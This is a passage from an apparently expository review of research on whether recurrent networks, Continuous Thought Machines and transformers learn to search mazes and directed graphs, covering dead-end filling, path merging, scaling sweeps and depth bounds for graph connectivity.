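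In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2026) used mazes with loops to find out what such networks had learned. They tested two networks, each with 0.78 million parameters, that other groups had trained on the usual 9 × 9 mazes. DT-Net is the recurrent network of Bansal and colleagues with both remedies. PI-Net is an implicit network, which uses a numerical solver to look for a state that the repeated block leaves unchanged, rather than running for a set number of ticks. It reads the answer from that state.

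Earlier tests had changed only the size of the maze. Knutson and colleagues also changed two other properties, one at a time. The first was percolation, the probability that the generator opens any given wall after building the maze. Since the maze already connects all its cells, every extra opening creates a loop. The second was the start position. The training mazes all start in a dead end, so the start has exactly one open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues also let the start fall in a corridor or at a junction.

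| Change from the training mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Larger mazes, up to 99 × 99 | solved every test maze with 3,000 ticks | nearly perfect on smaller mazes, worse above 59 × 59 |
| Start anywhere, at 9 × 9 | accuracy fell from 100% to 72% | accuracy fell from 100% to 94% |
| Loops | accuracy dropped sharply as soon as loops appeared | almost the same drop |

Running the networks for more ticks helped only with larger mazes. DT-Net's accuracy on mazes with loops did not improve after 30 ticks, and the failures with other starting points persisted however long either network ran. PI-Net's results on larger mazes also depended on its solver. The preprint version of *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* reports that PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze until Knutson and colleagues allowed the solver to store far more intermediate states.

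On mazes with loops, DT-Net's errors look like those of dead-end filling, which also leaves the loops in its answer. Knutson and colleagues programmed dead-end filling and ran it on 143,000 mazes of different sizes and percolation values, all with the start in a dead end. DT-Net gave the same output on 98.8% of them, including cases where that output was wrong. PI-Net's answers were often similar but lacked some segments, so they seldom matched exactly.

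Dead-end filling can't be the whole explanation. The programmed rule exempts the start and works equally well wherever the start lies, but DT-Net fails on 28% of the 9 × 9 mazes with unrestricted starts. Its mistakes are often in the starting square or right next to it, and its accuracy is lower when the start has more neighbours. DT-Net probably learned an approximation of the rule that also relies on the start having one neighbour, as it did in every training maze.

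Dead-end filling is not search, because it never considers several routes and picks one. It is not a heuristic either, since it takes many steps that depend on each other and is always correct on mazes without loops. In the training mazes, removing dead ends and finding the shortest route give identical answers, so training cannot favour one over the other. Knutson and colleagues suggest that networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the data. They connect this with goal misgeneralization, as in the agent that learned to seek red objects instead of doors. The term fits loosely, because these experiments do not show that DT-Net represents a goal.

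### Training on loops

To include loops in training, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with different percolation values: a DT-Net, a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, and a 30-layer feed-forward network called FF-Net. Training at a percolation of only 0.01 greatly raised accuracy across the test mazes, most of all for DT-Net. They suggest that DT-Net may have switched to a different kind of algorithm that can handle loops.

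But the networks trained on loops did worse on larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm that Knutson and colleagues could identify. In one published example, IT-Net returned a valid route of length 11 where the shortest had length 8. DT-Net and IT-Net generalized about equally well despite their different designs and training methods, so the variety of the training mazes seems to matter more than which of the two networks is used. Only the DT-Net trained without loops solved larger mazes perfectly, and its task was a narrow one for which a local rule is enough. These experiments trained only on 9 × 9 mazes, and training on larger mazes with loops might have given different results.

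Results on chess puzzles suggest the same conclusion, but less clearly. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on the 600,000 easiest puzzles in a set and tested them on the next 100,000. The feed-forward network found 61.2% of the best moves, the original recurrent network 78.8%, and the network with both remedies 82.7%. The remedies still helped on much harder puzzles, but accuracy seemed to reach a ceiling. There is no known simple rule for single squares that solves chess puzzles, so a network that had learned a general way of comparing moves should have gained more from extra ticks. The comparison with mazes is uncertain because the board always has 64 squares and puzzle difficulty is based on the ratings of human players. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that a higher-rated puzzle may not need more computation.

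### What the ticks settle into

Bansal and colleagues found that their networks' features changed less with each tick and concluded that the networks converge to a fixed point, a state that further ticks do not change. Knutson and colleagues checked this by running DT-Net for 3,400 ticks on 100 mazes of each size and examining the last 400 states. They used topological data analysis, which counts the clusters and loops in a set of points.

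DT-Net ended up alternating between two states on all of the 39 × 39 mazes and on 79 of the 9 × 9 mazes. On the other 9 × 9 mazes, it settled on a single state in 15 cases and jumped back and forth between two closed loops of states in a few. PI-Net always reached a fixed point, as its design encourages, but solved fewer of the large mazes. Alternating between two states doesn't affect DT-Net's answer, because its output layers translate both states into the same one. However, a program that stops the network once its state no longer changes would never stop it in these cases.

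### A network that must write out the route

A local rule can solve a maze if the network gives a separate answer for each square. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, tried to prevent this by asking for the route itself. Their network outputs a list of 100 moves, each left, right, up, down or wait. It also gets no labels for positions in the image, so it has to choose where to look next based on what it has already seen.

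The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) is a recurrent network in which each neuron has its own small network. In the maze version, this small network processes the neuron's last 25 incoming signals, whereas neurons in most networks react only to the current one. The CTM compares the activity of pairs of neurons over time and uses the result to decide which part of the image to attend to next and what answer to give. Darlow and colleagues trained it with 75 ticks (recurrent steps) on 45,000 mazes of 39 × 39 squares. The training curriculum counted only the moves the network already predicted correctly plus the next five, so the network learned routes from the start outwards.

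"Continuous Thought Machines" compares the CTM with a feed-forward network and with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Only the CTM reached high accuracy on new mazes, even though it had the fewest parameters, 32 million against 42 to 109 million. The best LSTM, with one layer and 50 ticks, failed on routes longer than about 20 moves, and the versions with 75 ticks did no better. Repeated computation alone therefore helped little, as with the flat LSTM in Sokoban.

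Darlow and colleagues varied the number of ticks in a parity task, but not in the maze task. In the parity task, the network receives 64 values of 1 or −1 and computes at each position whether the number of −1s so far is even or odd. Accuracy generally rose as the number of ticks increased from 1 to 100. With 10 ticks the CTM got about half of the sequence right, and with 75 or 100 some training runs reached 100%. Results differed considerably between seeds. The versions with more ticks usually also had longer memories and more parameters (4.9 million with 1 tick, 6.6 million with 100), so the ticks were not the only cause of the improvement. The LSTMs did best with 10 ticks, at 67%, and their training became unstable with more.

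On mazes, extra ticks had a narrower effect. Darlow and colleagues ran the trained CTM for twice its usual 75 ticks on a maze whose route was much longer than 100 moves. Its attention kept following the route past the point where training had stopped, but the output could not show this because it has room for only 100 moves. To solve longer routes, they used a program that moves the start to the last valid position on the predicted route and runs the CTM again. This worked almost perfectly on 39 × 39 mazes with routes of any length, but accuracy declined on 99 × 99 mazes, which they suspect is because the start and goal are farther apart. A hand-written loop around the network supplied the repetition, so this result is weaker evidence of a scalable learned procedure than the 2,000 uninterrupted ticks of Bansal and colleagues.

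The CTM also does not determine how long it runs. Darlow and colleagues propose stopping it once its certainty reaches a threshold that the user sets. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), which examined the image-classifying version, describes a tick budget fixed in advance, with no halting mechanism.

Darlow and colleagues interpret the attention patterns as signs that the CTM imagines future positions in the maze. The patterns show where the network attends, but not how it chooses a branch at a junction. If its attention follows the correct route without entering the wrong branches, an earlier computation may already have ruled them out, and that computation could be as local as dead-end filling. Writing out the route makes the output harder to produce, but the route through a maze without loops is still unique. Darlow and colleagues varied maze size and route length. Adding loops, as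 Knutson and colleagues did, would show more directly whether the CTM compares routes.

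## Transformers searching directed graphs of growing size

In a picture of a maze, connected squares sit side by side, so a rule about single squares can solve it. A shuffled list of edges is harder to exploit because the next edge of a route can be anywhere in the list. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on such lists to find out whether language models are poor at search because of a lack of data, too few parameters or the transformer design itself. They ruled out a lack of data by generating new graphs throughout training, then increased the size of the graphs and of the networks.

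### The task

The graphs are directed and acyclic, so every edge points one way and no route returns to a node it has left. The task is otherwise the same as for the seven-node graph in the first section. One example has the edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, with 8 as the start and 6 as the goal. The route through 3 reaches the goal in two steps, and the route through 4 ends at node 1, also after two steps. The lookahead is therefore two, and the answer is 3.

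*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Saparov co-wrote, restates lookahead in terms of breadth-first search, which visits all nodes one step from the start, then all nodes two steps away, and so on. The lookahead is the number of rounds needed to determine the first move. A chain of a thousand nodes has a lookahead of one, because its start has only one neighbour.

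The same task can be framed as finding a proof. If node 8 stands for "Alice is a mammal", 3 for "Alice is warm-blooded" and 6 for "Alice can shiver", then each edge is an if-then rule and a route from 8 to 6 is a proof that Alice can shiver. Saparov and colleagues argue that a model has to solve this task to generalize to harder reasoning, since almost every logic contains rules of this kind.

### Three ways to generate training graphs

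The naive generator puts the nodes in a row and gives each one up to four parents (earlier nodes with an edge to it), most often just one, with probability 5/8. It then shuffles the names and picks a start and a goal connected by a route. In a sample of ten million such graphs with 41 nodes, almost none had a lookahead above six. A network that looks only four steps ahead is therefore right on nearly every training graph, so training does little to make it look further.

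The star generator places the start at the centre of several equally long branches and the goal at the end of one, as in the seven-node graph. Long lookaheads are common, but the structure is very regular. The start has no parent and every other node has exactly one, so a network that traces back from the goal never has to choose between two parents.

The balanced generator draws the lookahead *L* first, so that all values are equally common. It builds a route of *L* edges from the start to the goal and attaches other branches of *L* or *L* + 1 edges to the start, so the network must look *L* steps ahead. To disguise this core, it adds a chain leading into the start and gives each remaining node up to three parents and up to three children, favoring nodes that already have many edges. The number of edges at a node is then a poor clue to its role, and tracing back from the goal can lead into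 dead ends.

### What six layers learned

For each generator, Saparov and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and a stated width of 16 on 883 million examples. Every token could attend to every other, whereas in most language models a token attends only to earlier ones. The graphs had at most 41 nodes, enough for a start node and two branches of 20 steps, so the largest possible lookahead was 20. The researchers trained a fourth network on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12.

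| Training graphs | Naive test graphs | Star test graphs | Balanced, lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

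The network trained on the full balanced range was right on at least 96% of test graphs at every lookahead. A very small transformer can thus learn this task almost perfectly if its training graphs contain enough deep problems and few shortcuts.

The naive network scored 99% on new graphs from its own generator, but its accuracy fell sharply at a lookahead of five. Accuracy rose again at longer lookaheads because fewer branches of that length fit into the graph, so a guess was more likely to be right. At a lookahead of 20 only two branches fit, and the network's accuracy of about 50% is what guessing would give. The star network handled deep problems but got a third of the naive graphs wrong, probably because it had never seen a node with several parents.

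The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 still answered 96% of graphs correctly at lookahead 14, but only 84% at 15, and its accuracy had fallen to chance by 17. Unlike the recurrent maze networks, this transformer cannot take extra steps on harder problems.

### Merging paths by hand

Saparov and colleagues propose that the network uses the method from the first section, which they call path merging. Every node's vector stores a set of reachable nodes. In each layer, all nodes update at once, each copying the set of a node at the edge of its own set and adding it to what it already has.

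Take a route S→A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H, hidden somewhere in a shuffled list of edges. At the beginning, every node has only itself in its set.

| Layer | S copies the set of | S now reaches as far as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, which contains only A | A |
| 2 | A, which now reaches B | B |
| 3 | B, which now reaches D | D |
| 4 | D, which now reaches H | H |

The third step works because B has been merging too, reaching C in the first layer and D in the second. In the same way, D reaches H by the end of the third layer, so S can cover the last four steps with a single copy. Nodes on wrong branches build their sets in parallel, and the right first move is to the neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. This counts as search in the broad sense, although the network does not rank the routes.

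With the largest possible merge in every layer, the reach is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps after layers one to six. The first layer only reads the edges, and the five merges after it are enough for a lookahead of 20, while four would reach only 16. In a slightly faster variant, a node copies from the node one step beyond its set, so the two sets do not overlap and their size doubles exactly, from 1 node to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Five layers instead of six would then be enough to cover the 21 nodes of a 20-step route. Either way, the number of layers needed grows very slowly with the lookahead. Ma and Sojoudi prove a similar doubling for their own construction, in which each extra layer doubles the distance that the network can check before a move.

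### How often the merges appear

To test for path merging, Saparov and colleagues traced which attention operations affected the answer on 2,000 graphs. In the network trained on the full balanced range, path merging accounted for 92% to 99% of graphs, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained network, it accounted for at most 5%.

In the naive network, the analysis found path merging in 88% of graphs with a lookahead of five, yet the network answered only 26% of such graphs correctly. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, it found path merging in 87% of graphs with a lookahead of 17, where accuracy was 53%. A network can therefore merge paths all the way along the correct route and still give the wrong answer, possibly because it also merges the wrong branches and cannot determine at the end which set contains the goal. The analysis is good evidence that merging takes place, but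 weaker evidence that merging alone determines the answer.

Many merges were also smaller than they could have been. The full-range network merged the largest available sets in 69% to 86% of its operations, and the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 did so in 65% to 80%. Saparov and colleagues point out that training does not push the network toward larger merges, because it has more layers than it needs and the training lookaheads do not line up with powers of two. They use this to explain the failure beyond a lookahead of 14, since a network can learn merges that are just large enough for its training graphs but too small for deeper ones.

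The direction of the search also varied. On 100 graphs with a lookahead of nine, nodes in the full-range network mostly copied from nodes closer to the start, at distances of 1, 1, 2 and 4 in the first four layers. These distances match the worked example, but here the sets grow backward from the goal. The other network seemed to work backward in some layers and forward in others. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction depends on the random seed. This remains a guess, because there were only two networks and their training ranges also differed.

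### Larger graphs, same network

The first scaling test used eight layers and the same stated width of 16, and increased the maximum graph size from 9 to 49 nodes. For each size, Saparov and colleagues trained networks from 14 seeds on 236 million balanced examples. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on training graphs. As the graphs grew, the share of successful runs fell almost to zero, and the lowest test error among those runs rose at an increasing rate.

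A lack of layers is unlikely to be the cause. Balanced graphs of 49 nodes have a lookahead of at most 24, and eight layers would reach 128 steps if every merge were as large as possible. The network could represent a solution but seldom learned one during training.

However, this low success rate was measured within 236 million training examples. The earlier six-layer network learned 41-node graphs almost perfectly, but it trained on 883 million examples, nearly four times as many, and in larger batches. The test therefore shows that success becomes rarer as graphs grow when the number of examples is fixed, but not how much more training the larger graphs need. Search depth also rises with graph size, because larger balanced graphs allow longer lookaheads.

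The network may have grown with the graphs. Each token's vector has a separate slot for every possible token and every possible position, so an input of 128 tokens needs 128 slots for positions alone. The full vector therefore cannot have a width of 16 unless some other step compresses it. An appendix mentions matching the width "for the same maximum input graph size", which also suggests that the vectors grew with the graphs.

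### Larger networks, same graphs

In the second test, the graphs stayed at 31 nodes and the networks had 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 or 60.4 million parameters, with four seeds for each size. Every network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, first reached a plateau close to 1. Larger networks reached the plateau sooner, but Saparov and colleagues saw no relation between a network's size and the amount of further training it needed to escape the plateau and solve the task.

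They repeated both tests with a design closer to that of current language models, in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens and the network learns its own codes for them. The results were similar, although these runs had only two seeds. Networks that read the edges as English-like sentences ("If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus") also found larger graphs harder. The sweeps covered the following ranges:

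| Task | Graph sizes with the network fixed | Network sizes with the graph fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Next node in one pass | 9 to 49 nodes | 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters, 31 nodes |
| Same, in the design closer to language models | 9 to 49 nodes | 2.2 to 60.4 million, 31 nodes |
| Same, in sentences | 6 to 30 nodes | none |
| Depth-first search | 11 to 47 nodes | 0.4 to 47.2 million, 35 nodes |
| Selection-inference | 13 to 45 nodes | 3.2 to 40.3 million, 45 nodes |

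### Writing the search out

The last two rows of the table are for experiments that test whether networks do better if they write the search out in small steps, as language models do in a chain of thought. Depth-first search follows one branch until it ends, then returns to the last node with an unexplored option. The network reads the graph and the nodes visited so far, and predicts the next node to visit. In the example with start 8 and goal 6, a search that has visited 8, 4 and 1 has reached a dead end and must continue with 3.

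This version does not require the network to look many steps ahead. Three layers were enough to learn it at every graph size tested, but larger graphs required more training. With 35-node graphs and 15 seeds, larger networks learned from fewer examples than small ones but needed much more total computation. Whether scale helps in this test therefore depends on whether data or computation is scarce.

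The layout of the input also mattered. A seven-layer network trained on 746 million ordinary examples was always right when it did not have to backtrack, but it was right 56% of the time at a backtrack distance of two and 15% of the time at a distance of 15. When Saparov and colleagues put random amounts of blank space between the visited nodes in the training examples, accuracy at a distance of 15 rose to 87%. They report that this change does not solve the difficulty with larger graphs.

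Selection-inference splits each search step into two. The network first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names one of its unvisited children. After the edges 8→4 and 4→1, the correct selection is 8 and the correct child is 3. Networks with four layers again struggled as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not learn the task with less computation. The networks selected nodes well but were poor at naming an unvisited child on large graphs. Naming a child only requires finding the right edge in the list and checking that the search has not used it. At least part of the difficulty with large graphs may therefore come from looking things up in a long, shuffled input rather than from planning ahead.

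### From these sweeps to larger models

Saparov and colleagues conclude that making transformers larger will not lead to robust search, and that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that, within the range they tested and with the same mix of training graphs, larger networks did not learn to search more easily than smaller ones.

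That range is small, since the largest network has 60.4 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models. Saparov and colleagues describe the sweep as an increase in width. Parameters grow roughly with the square of width, so if the number of layers stayed the same, a 67-fold increase in parameters would mean only about eight times the width. None of the experiments isolates the effect of depth. Eight layers are enough in principle to search 31-node graphs, but a deeper network might still learn to search them more easily.

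Four seeds are also few for a task in which results vary so much from run to run. Suppose that training succeeds half the time for a small network and three quarters of the time for a large one. With four runs of each, the large network will succeed no more often than the small one in about a third of such experiments, so a moderate benefit from size could easily go unnoticed. The sweep would probably have revealed a large and consistent benefit, though, so it is evidence against the idea that search comes easily with width.

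Saparov and colleagues name three things that might change the result: much larger models, a curriculum and looped transformers. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) later tested a curriculum on graph search, with target lookaheads from 96 to 256. At every target up to 128, training with a curriculum reached 98% accuracy 1.25 to 2.27 times faster than training without one. Search is therefore learnable at a lookahead of 128, which is more than six times the maximum in the 41-node graphs. The comparison does not show that the curriculum made an otherwise impossible task possible.

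*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a looped transformer with a single layer can solve reachability in 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops, where D is the longest distance. For a distance of 20, that is six loops. The path merging worked through above also takes six layers, one to read the edges and five to merge, but each layer has its own parameters, whereas the looped network reuses one set. The proof replaces the usual normalization with a simple threshold and sets the parameters by hand, so it does not show whether training would find them.

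Much larger models are harder to assess, because they differ from the small networks in many ways besides size. Rameshkumar and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3-mini and o3 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1, all from 2024 and 2025, to write out the whole route. On an older benchmark with an average lookahead below two, R1 solved 96% of the graphs and V3 solved 79%. R1 is V3 after further training that rewards correct reasoning, so the gain cannot come from a larger network. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough.

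The models also failed on long chains without branches. A chain of any length has a lookahead of one, so the model only has to keep finding the next edge. A low score on a large graph may reflect errors in reading the list of edges as well as a failure to search, as with the small networks that could not name an unvisited child.

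## How many layers graph search needs, and when training uses them

In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did not learn graph search more easily than smaller ones. The interpretation of this result depends on whether the networks had enough layers for the task. Theorists have worked out how the required number of layers grows with the graph, and several experiments have tested whether networks learn to use the layers they have.

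### Connectivity with logarithmic depth

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path joins two nodes. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a transformer can solve it with a depth proportional to log *D*, where *D* is the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. Doubling the diameter therefore adds only a fixed number of layers, and the width needs to grow only as a small power of the input length. The proof compares a transformer to a group of computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds, and shows that a transformer can carry out each round in about one layer. A known method for such computers finds the connected parts of a graph in a number of rounds proportional to log *D*.

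Assuming an unproven conjecture, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky also prove that the depth of a narrow transformer must grow at least as fast as log *D*. The conjecture, which computer scientists believe is true, is that machines with limited memory need about log *N* rounds to distinguish one ring of *N* nodes from two rings of *N*/2 nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so the surroundings of a single node don't show which case it is.

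To test whether training finds such fast methods, the same researchers used a pointer-following task. The network reads a sequence such as b a e b c a b e b d e a. The first hop goes from the last letter, a, back to the previous a and ends at the letter after it, b. The second hop goes back to the b before that one and ends at c. For *k* hops, ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough, although the task seems to require *k* steps. The researchers trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Those with four layers learned up to four hops, those with five up to eight, and those with six up to 16, as the formula predicts. Wider networks showed the same pattern. Training thus used every available layer, but the task had no branches to choose between.

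A depth proportional to log *D* could still be 5 layers or 500. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives an exact count for one construction, which also works on directed graphs. For every pair of nodes *i* and *j*, the network records whether a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from *i* to *j*. Two more layers double this length by checking for a midpoint that *i* can reach and that can reach *j*. A graph of *n* nodes takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes. The network also needs a blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and end, about 2.1 million for 128 nodes, so the construction proves that the depth is sufficient but is not a practical design.

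Greater width is a poor substitute for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove, under standard conjectures about computational complexity, that a network of fixed depth would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. They also trained networks on 100 million sequences of reorderings of five objects, where the network has to give the combined effect after each reordering, and measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. According to the curves they fitted, going from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512 raises this length from about 23 items to more than 300, while going from a width of 128 to 1,024 with six layers raises it only from about 9 to 30. They used the best seed for each size, so these figures describe what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

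Directed graphs may also require more width. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) sorts graph problems by the size of transformer that can solve them. Its construction for undirected connectivity has logarithmic depth and a small width. Its constructions for directed reachability and shortest paths also have logarithmic depth, but their width grows slightly faster than the square root of the input length. The paper does not prove that this extra width is necessary.

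Sanford, Fatemi and their co-authors also trained a 60-million-parameter transformer on random graphs from the GraphQA benchmark. With 1,000 training examples, it scored 92.9% on connectivity and 57.4% on shortest paths. With 100,000 examples, it scored 98.0% and 97.1%. An 11-billion-parameter model pretrained on text reached 92.8% on shortest paths after 1,000 examples, which they see as a sign that the task needs very many parameters. But the small model did better than the large one once it had a hundred times as much data, so the gap at 1,000 examples may come from the small model's lack of data or pretraining rather than its size.

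### Depth-first search, one written step at a time

The results so far concern networks that answer in a single pass. A network that writes out its search only has to find the next step each time, and Ma and Sojoudi work out the minimum number of layers this takes. Their task is the depth-first search of Saparov and colleagues on a directed graph with *N* nodes, except that the network also writes out each return to a node's parent when the node has no unvisited child left.

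They measure a network by its representation size, which is the number of attention heads times the width times the number of bits per value. This is how much information one layer can deliver to a single token. They prove that a one-layer network needs a representation size of at least order *N*² on dense graphs, where the number of edges grows as *N*². The difficulty is that the input lists each edge as two separate tokens, so 8→3 appears as 8 and then 3. To find the child of node 8, the network has to pick the token 3 because it comes after an 8, but in a single layer the vector for 3 contains nothing about the token before it. So the output token has to collect enough information to work out the pairing for any edge. The proof translates this into a known communication problem, in which a sender who does not know which of *M* bits the receiver wants has to send about *M* bits.

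Adding a second layer can reduce the representation size from order *N*² to order *N* log *N*. For 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into its vector, so the vector for 3 now represents the whole edge 8→3. In the second layer, one attention head finds the children of the current node and cancels those the search has already visited. Another head gives the parent a lower score, so the network picks it only when no unvisited child is left. The number of parameters does not shrink in the same way, because the weight matrices have on the order of *N*² entries in both cases.

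With more layers, the network can check whether the goal is near before it enters a branch. In a network with *k* ≥ 3 layers, the first layer prepares the edges, and the second records which nodes are one step away. Each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles that distance, and the last layer chooses the move. The network can then look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, including the move to the child:

- 4 layers: 1 + 2 = 3 steps
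- 8 layers: 1 + 32 = 33 steps
- 12 layers: 1 + 512 = 513 steps

The check only determines whether the goal is within range. If several children qualify, the network takes the lowest-numbered one, even if another is closer to the goal. If none qualifies, it continues with ordinary depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi therefore don't claim that the search becomes exponentially shorter. The formula's values are also not an upper limit on what *k* layers can do. With six layers, the formula gives nine steps, but the six-layer network of Saparov and colleagues solved lookaheads of 20.

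Ma and Sojoudi's proof about learning covers only the two-layer network without this extra lookahead, and it makes strong assumptions. They set the first layer by hand and fix part of the second, so training adjusts only which tokens the two heads attend to, and it starts from specially chosen values. Every training example is a relabelled copy of the same graph, in which a short path leads to a hub with *K* children. Each example gives the correct search steps, which visit each child in turn, return to the hub and then go back up the path. The goal is not connected to this part of the graph, so the search always visits every child.

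Under these conditions, they prove that the error approaches zero on every directed graph with *N* nodes, including graphs with cycles. In an experiment with 16 nodes, they tested 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, and the network eventually chose correctly in all of them. Training on a single small graph can therefore produce a general search rule, but the written steps show the network how to search. Saparov and colleagues trained all layers of their depth-first networks on varied graphs, and larger graphs still required more training. Neither result shows that training would produce the longer lookahead of the deeper networks.

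### Training graphs that are too deep or too shallow

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines how the training graphs affect whether a network uses its depth. The network receives an undirected graph as one token per node, each listing that node's neighbours, and must decide for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. The theory uses a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the previous ones.

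With *L* layers, this network can handle distances of up to 3^*L*. If every node's vector already lists all nodes within distance *r*, two nodes up to 2*r* apart have overlapping lists, so attention can match them. Copying one node's list to the other extends the second node's list to nodes up to 3*r* away. Each layer therefore triples the reach, to 3 after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. Ye and colleagues also prove that 3^*L* is the maximum if no weight is negative. They did not impose this condition in training, but the limit still held. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 steps apart, but both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9.

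They then trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, where each possible edge had an 8% chance of existing. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind. But they got almost no graph entirely right if it consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate groups of ten with every node connected to all the others in its group. Two layers were enough for these graphs, because the greatest distance in them is nine.

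Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a heuristic based on degree, the number of edges at a node. In the simplified network, the weights divide into a part that follows edges and a part that ignores them and predicts a connection when both nodes have a high degree. The second part is often right on dense random graphs, but it wrongly predicts connections between two separate groups of well-connected nodes. If a training graph contains connected nodes more than 3^*L* steps apart, the first part cannot detect the connection. Only the degree heuristic can reduce the error on such pairs, so training strengthens it. Disconnected graphs weaken the heuristic because it makes false predictions on them, so the mix of training graphs determines which part dominates.

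As this explanation implies, the same standard transformer also solved the two-chain graphs and did better on the fully connected groups when Ye and colleagues trained it only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine. Training the simplified network still worked when a small share of the graphs were deeper.

Training graphs can also have too small a diameter. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks, which can reach three steps, on graphs with a maximum diameter of two, three or four. With a maximum of four, the networks struggled to learn the edge-following method. With a maximum of two, they learned it but failed on longer distances. A maximum of three, equal to the networks' capacity, worked best.

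This may explain why adding layers did not help the standard transformers. By the simplified network's formula, three layers can reach 27 steps, but no path in a 20-node graph is longer than 19, so the deeper networks cannot have failed because the graphs exceeded their capacity. More likely, they failed because random graphs contain few pairs of nodes far enough apart to make a network use all its layers. The naive generator of Saparov and colleagues had the same weakness.

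### Learning a graph from its connections

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025), the input contains only two nodes, without the graph's edges, and the network answers whether a path leads from the first to the second. It trains on most pairs of nodes from one fixed graph and has to infer the answers for the others. The experiments vary width, graph size and training compute, but every network has four layers. Each experiment uses ten seeds.

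Some of the graphs are grids, whose edges all point towards higher coordinates. In a two-dimensional grid, node (2, 3) can reach (5, 7) but not (5, 1), because the second coordinate would have to decrease. If a network learns the coordinates, it can answer by comparing them instead of searching. The other graphs consist of separate chains.

On a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, the networks were almost perfect on the held-out pairs, and wider networks had a lower test error. On 100 nodes in ten chains, increasing the size of the node vectors from 32 to 1,024 did not improve accuracy. With ten chains and vectors of size 256, accuracy rose from about 60% for 50 nodes to 80% for 100 and close to 100% for 200 or more. Grids with more dimensions were also harder, and adding nodes again helped more than adding width. But a larger graph supplies more training pairs, so these results don't separate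 the effect of graph size from that of the amount of data.

Two coordinates are enough for chains, although Roy and Saparov suggest that chains are difficult because there is no simple set of coordinates for them. For example, in the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, we can number the nodes chain by chain, then number them again with the chains in reverse order. This gives A (1, 4), B (2, 5), C (3, 6), D (4, 1), E (5, 2) and F (6, 3). Both coordinates increase along a chain, but between nodes in different chains one increases while the other decreases, so the comparison rule from the grids gives the correct answer. The method works for any number of chains. The networks could therefore have represented a simple solution, but training on the smaller graphs did not find it.

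### What a failed scaling experiment can show

These results show whether too few layers could have caused a failure. In the experiments that enlarged the network, Saparov and colleagues used balanced graphs of 31 nodes, whose lookahead is at most 15. Path merging needs five layers for this lookahead. If a network with at least five layers fails on these graphs, the problem is in its training. The cause might be the mix of graphs, the number of examples or an unlucky seed, and the failure does not show that transformers cannot search. When a two-layer network in the experiments of Ye and colleagues fails on nodes ten steps apart, the failure shows a capacity limit but not whether a deeper network would learn the task.

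A sudden drop in accuracy at a certain distance could mean that the network has too few layers or that training did not teach it to use them. The network that Saparov and colleagues trained on naive graphs also showed such a drop, although it had more layers than it needed. Varying the number of layers and the training graphs separately would show which one changes the distance at which accuracy drops.

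If a standard transformer with three or four layers fails at a lookahead of 15 on a shuffled list of directed edges, we can't tell from the theorems described here whether it had too few layers. The general lower bound is only that depth must grow in proportion to log *D*, and it depends on a conjecture. The exact limit of 3^*L* applies to undirected graphs in a particular input format.

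## Star graphs trained at one fixed number of steps

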